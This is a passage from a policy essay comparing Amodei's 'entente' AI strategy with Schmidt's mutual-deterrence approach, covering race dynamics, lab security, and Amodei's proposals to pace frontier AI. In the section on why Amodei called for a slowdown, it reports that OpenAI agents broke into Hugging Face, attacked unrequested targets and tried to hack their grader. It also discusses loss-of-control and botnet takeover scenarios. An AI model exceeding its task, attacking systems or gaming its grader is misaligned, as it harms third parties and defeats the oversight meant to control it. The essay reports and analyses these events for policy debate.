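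Amodei expects weaker rivals to give up, while Schmidt and his co-authors expect them to attack. Both could be right, because they describe different stages. A rival has little to gain by attacking a coalition that already has overwhelming superiority. But while the coalition is still building that superiority, the rival's chance of stopping it shrinks every month, which is a reason to act soon. In his entente argument, Amodei discusses life after the lead is secure in much more detail than how to get there safely.

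In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) presses this point against Amodei. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became durable. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who responded to Mythos Preview by saying that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the remark to show how valuable the lead is, but it is equally good evidence that the lead already frightens people.

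The entente's offer to share AI's benefits is supposed to calm such fears, but its admirers openly describe it as a step toward political change in China. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the strategy because democracies could first offer AI's benefits in exchange for non-aggression, and then use AI to defeat censorship until the Chinese people achieved democratic reforms themselves. Many readers would consider that a wonderful result, but the Communist Party, which has to accept the offer, would lose power.

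A rough calculation shows how much Beijing would have to trust the coalition to accept its offer. Suppose Beijing assigns a value of 70 to a coalition victory that leaves the Party in power, 10 to one in which the coalition pushes the Party out, and 50 to resistance, with all its risks. Accepting then makes sense only if Beijing is at least two-thirds confident that the coalition will leave the Party in power. If more generous benefits raise the 70 to 90, Beijing still needs to be at least 50% confident. The coalition's military superiority makes the offer hard to refuse, but it also makes the promise less credible, because the stronger the coalition becomes, the less China could do if the promise were broken.

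### Cyber power for supremacy or denial

The two strategies need many of the same tools, including AI that finds software flaws and agencies that can get into a rival's networks. Under MAIM, a government would use them to stop any bid for monopoly, and would accept that rivals could do the same to its own projects. Under the entente, democracies would use cyber power to protect their lead and, if necessary, to overpower an adversary.

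The two strategies conflict most directly over security at AI laboratories. Amodei wants much more of it, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that his company, Anthropic, has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Hendrycks would welcome most of this work, but he wants a superpower to still be able to break in, so that it can stop a project without resorting to missiles.

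Amodei replies persuasively that a laboratory cannot let Chinese spies in to sabotage a model without also letting them steal it. Theft would wipe out the lead and give dangerous capabilities to a state with weaker safeguards. MAIM's supporters have to accept some risk of theft in exchange for stability, and they have not said how much risk they would tolerate.

### The entente's best replies

A standoff based on mutual vulnerability may favour the less scrupulous side. China can keep a project secret more easily than the United States can, so its projects might be harder to sabotage. If Chinese sabotage worked half the time and American sabotage one time in five, a secret American project would have a 50% chance of surviving and a Chinese one 80%. A standoff would also do nothing for people living under dictatorships, whose governments could keep improving their surveillance during it.

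Schmidt and his co-authors can reply that the United States has formidable intelligence agencies and that China depends on a fragile supply of chips. Their case would be stronger if they addressed the imbalance openly. Still, the imbalance is mainly a reason to invest in intelligence and insist on inspections, and it supports seeking superiority only if those fail.

Amodei's other reply is that someone will lead anyway, so if nobody can stop the race, the remaining choice is who gets ahead. In June, Seth (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Bessent's version of this view in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, and Amodei cited Bessent with approval in September. Schmidt told Congress much the same. According to *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Amodei fears a Chinese lead because China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance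 state". He also worries about what an autocracy could do with an unmatched weapon. Authoritarian rule at home does not by itself make a state a threat abroad, but a state's intentions can change faster than its capabilities.

The argument that someone must lead justifies being ahead, but it does not show that the leader should turn its advantage into supremacy, or that a small lead would allow it to. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop and needs enough strength to deter China, but he calls the argument "an incomplete link chain". The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also need minerals, factories, trained units and a way to reach the fighting. For any advantage, he would ask whether it works outside a benchmark, whether a country can deploy it at scale, whether it defeats the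 other side's countermeasures, and whether it would last beyond the next model release.

Anyone who claims that a lead of a few months will let China dominate democracies should have to answer these questions. The entente's supporters have one answer, which is that if AI began to improve itself quickly, a small lead in models might become a large lead in everything else, and the factories would matter less. Bauschard asks why, in that case, anyone should assume that the United States would still control its AI.

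### Who controls the winning system?

In his 2024 reply to the entente argument, Max Tegmark mainly argues that companies are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because everyone loses if anybody builds a system that people cannot control. He wants countries to develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes, and to set binding safety standards that keep their own companies from going further.

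His objection is damaging because every later step of the entente depends on control. A coalition that cannot control its AI cannot use it to build military superiority or share its benefits. But racing could still be the better choice for someone who feared a Chinese victory enough. The following example uses illustrative figures, with a controlled American victory worth 100 and a loss of control by anyone worth −100.

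| | America races | America alone slows down | Both slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner keeps control | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the winner is American | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Expected value if a controlled Chinese victory is worth 0 | 8 | 35 | 62 |
| Expected value if a controlled Chinese victory is worth −100 | −4 | −10 | 44 |

On these numbers, racing is better than slowing down unilaterally only for someone who rates a Chinese victory below about −82, nearly as bad as losing control altogether. A slowdown by both countries is best whether the rating is above or below that threshold. Much of the disagreement between Tegmark and Amodei is about how bad a Chinese victory would be and how much the odds of control would improve with extra time.

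Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI in general could escape human control while assuming that the same systems will remain obedient tools of the state in China. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will run the risk of misalignment and that, even if they avoid it, China could dominate democracies militarily.

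The weaker part of that passage is Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, calls this patently untrue and points out that OpenAI had just admitted to six more examples of concerning behaviour by its models. Shultz also objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control. Anthropic's figures on published safety tests suggest that Chinese laboratories have done less, but the most alarming failure of 2026 happened at an American company.

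### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

Puel (2026) describes Amodei's essay of 12 September as a reversal of his January view that a slowdown was impossible (*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

One is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He writes that, if unchecked, this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

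The other is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. They also tried to hack the "grader", the program that scored their performance. No one was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months one might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

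That forecast is much less certain than the incident. A company under attack did contain the agents, and defenders will also have better AI in a year. Amodei is more persuasive when he declines to treat the incident as one company's failure, since he reports similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. The incident is awkward for the entente argument because one of the leading companies in the leading democracy lost control of its own agents.

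Amodei says he did not support a pause in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models much more informative, and believes that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. He proposes three steps to gain that time, though they need not happen strictly in order.

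1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company admits outside evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the problems of verification seriously.

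### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles, and Parekh (2026) gives more detail on them in *AI*, an investor's newsletter.

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess each frontier model when it began training or internal use, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
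- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release or an internal training run.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan would become compulsory.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
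- **Pacing the frontier.** An agency would stop companies from training or deploying models whose abilities had outgrown their safety and security. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute.

Parekh calls the power to block training "something close to a license to train" and considers it the essay's most far-reaching idea. That power would cover the internal models that Hassabis's tests would miss. Amodei wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that compliance should not protect companies from liability for the harm they cause.

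Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. Constantin reports that it has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety work, joining dozens who moved earlier. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to improve future models.

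These steps cost money, so they count for more than a statement would, but they are small relative to the problem. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company needs 120 days to produce each new generation and stops all work on new capabilities during the wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could continue working with older models. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported only weeks earlier that METR found the pace had doubled, and a cycle 12% longer would leave most of that acceleration in place.

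OpenAI published its own essay the same day. Parekh reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. They did not propose government enforcement.

### What he kept of the democratic lead

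Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September he wrote that any slowdown within the democracies should be "limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China.

Amodei also still supports measures to protect the lead, which Shultz lists as a ban on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, and stronger security at AI companies. In the November essay, according to Mowshowitz, Amodei backs three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). He argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He has welcomed the new channel to Beijing for AI incidents, but in a September television interview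 he would say only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons. He described his position on China as hawkish.

American companies can delay by no more than their lead without falling behind China. If they are six months ahead and drop to half speed while China carries on, China draws level after a year, and the Americans have gained six months for safety work. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Amodei wants an extra year or two. The current lead is too short for that, but the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped in May to secure through tighter export controls would match it almost exactly. Export controls are therefore part of his safety plan as well as his plan for competing with China.

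The proposed speed limit has the same problem. If a legal wait of 90 days had its full effect in the example above, American companies would work at 57% of their former speed and lose a six-month lead in about 14 months. Chinese laboratories that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat, so the lead would last longer. Even so, the United States would eventually have to relax the law, delay China further or reach an agreement.

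Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks Amodei relies too little on an agreement with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei proposes nearly the reverse order, in which democracies would keep their lead, slow down within it and seek a deal from there.

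### How much disagreement remains

Amodei and Hassabis now nearly agree on how fast AI should advance. Both want outside testing, government support and a slowdown that eventually includes China. Amodei would give the state more power, and he is much more explicit about holding China back while negotiating with it.

Amodei has also moved closer to Schmidt and his co-authors than the word "entente" suggests. They proposed that fully automated AI research should be the point at which rivals resort to sabotage, and he now wants a law to keep American companies from reaching that point. If the law worked and China could verify it, Beijing would have much less reason to attack an American data centre. Evaluators embedded in American laboratories could supply some of the evidence, but only if China trusted them.

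The remaining disagreement is about the lead itself. Anthropic wrote in May that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". In Schmidt's paper, a large advantage frightens a rival into acting. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the alliance in Amodei's June essay, with its shared supply chains and export controls, as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". After his September essay, Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relayed attacks on his China measures. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and gains from the quarrel, but one would expect a government to react this way when told that it may negotiate once it is further behind.

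Anthropic is probably right that China would take an offer more seriously from a stronger competitor. A lead gives Washington something to trade, such as access to chips, but it helps in a negotiation only if Washington is willing to give some of it up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that paces both countries. Schmidt and his co-authors could support the purpose of that pressure, provided the deal offered China more than a delay before losing.

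Amodei has not said how much of the democracies' lead over China he would give up for a slowdown that inspectors could verify. If he would accept near-parity under strong inspections, his disagreement with Schmidt's paper would mainly be about how to get there. If he insists that democracies stay ahead under any agreement, Beijing would have to trust them never to use their lead to impose their will, and Schmidt and his co-authors do not expect a superpower to trust its rival that far.
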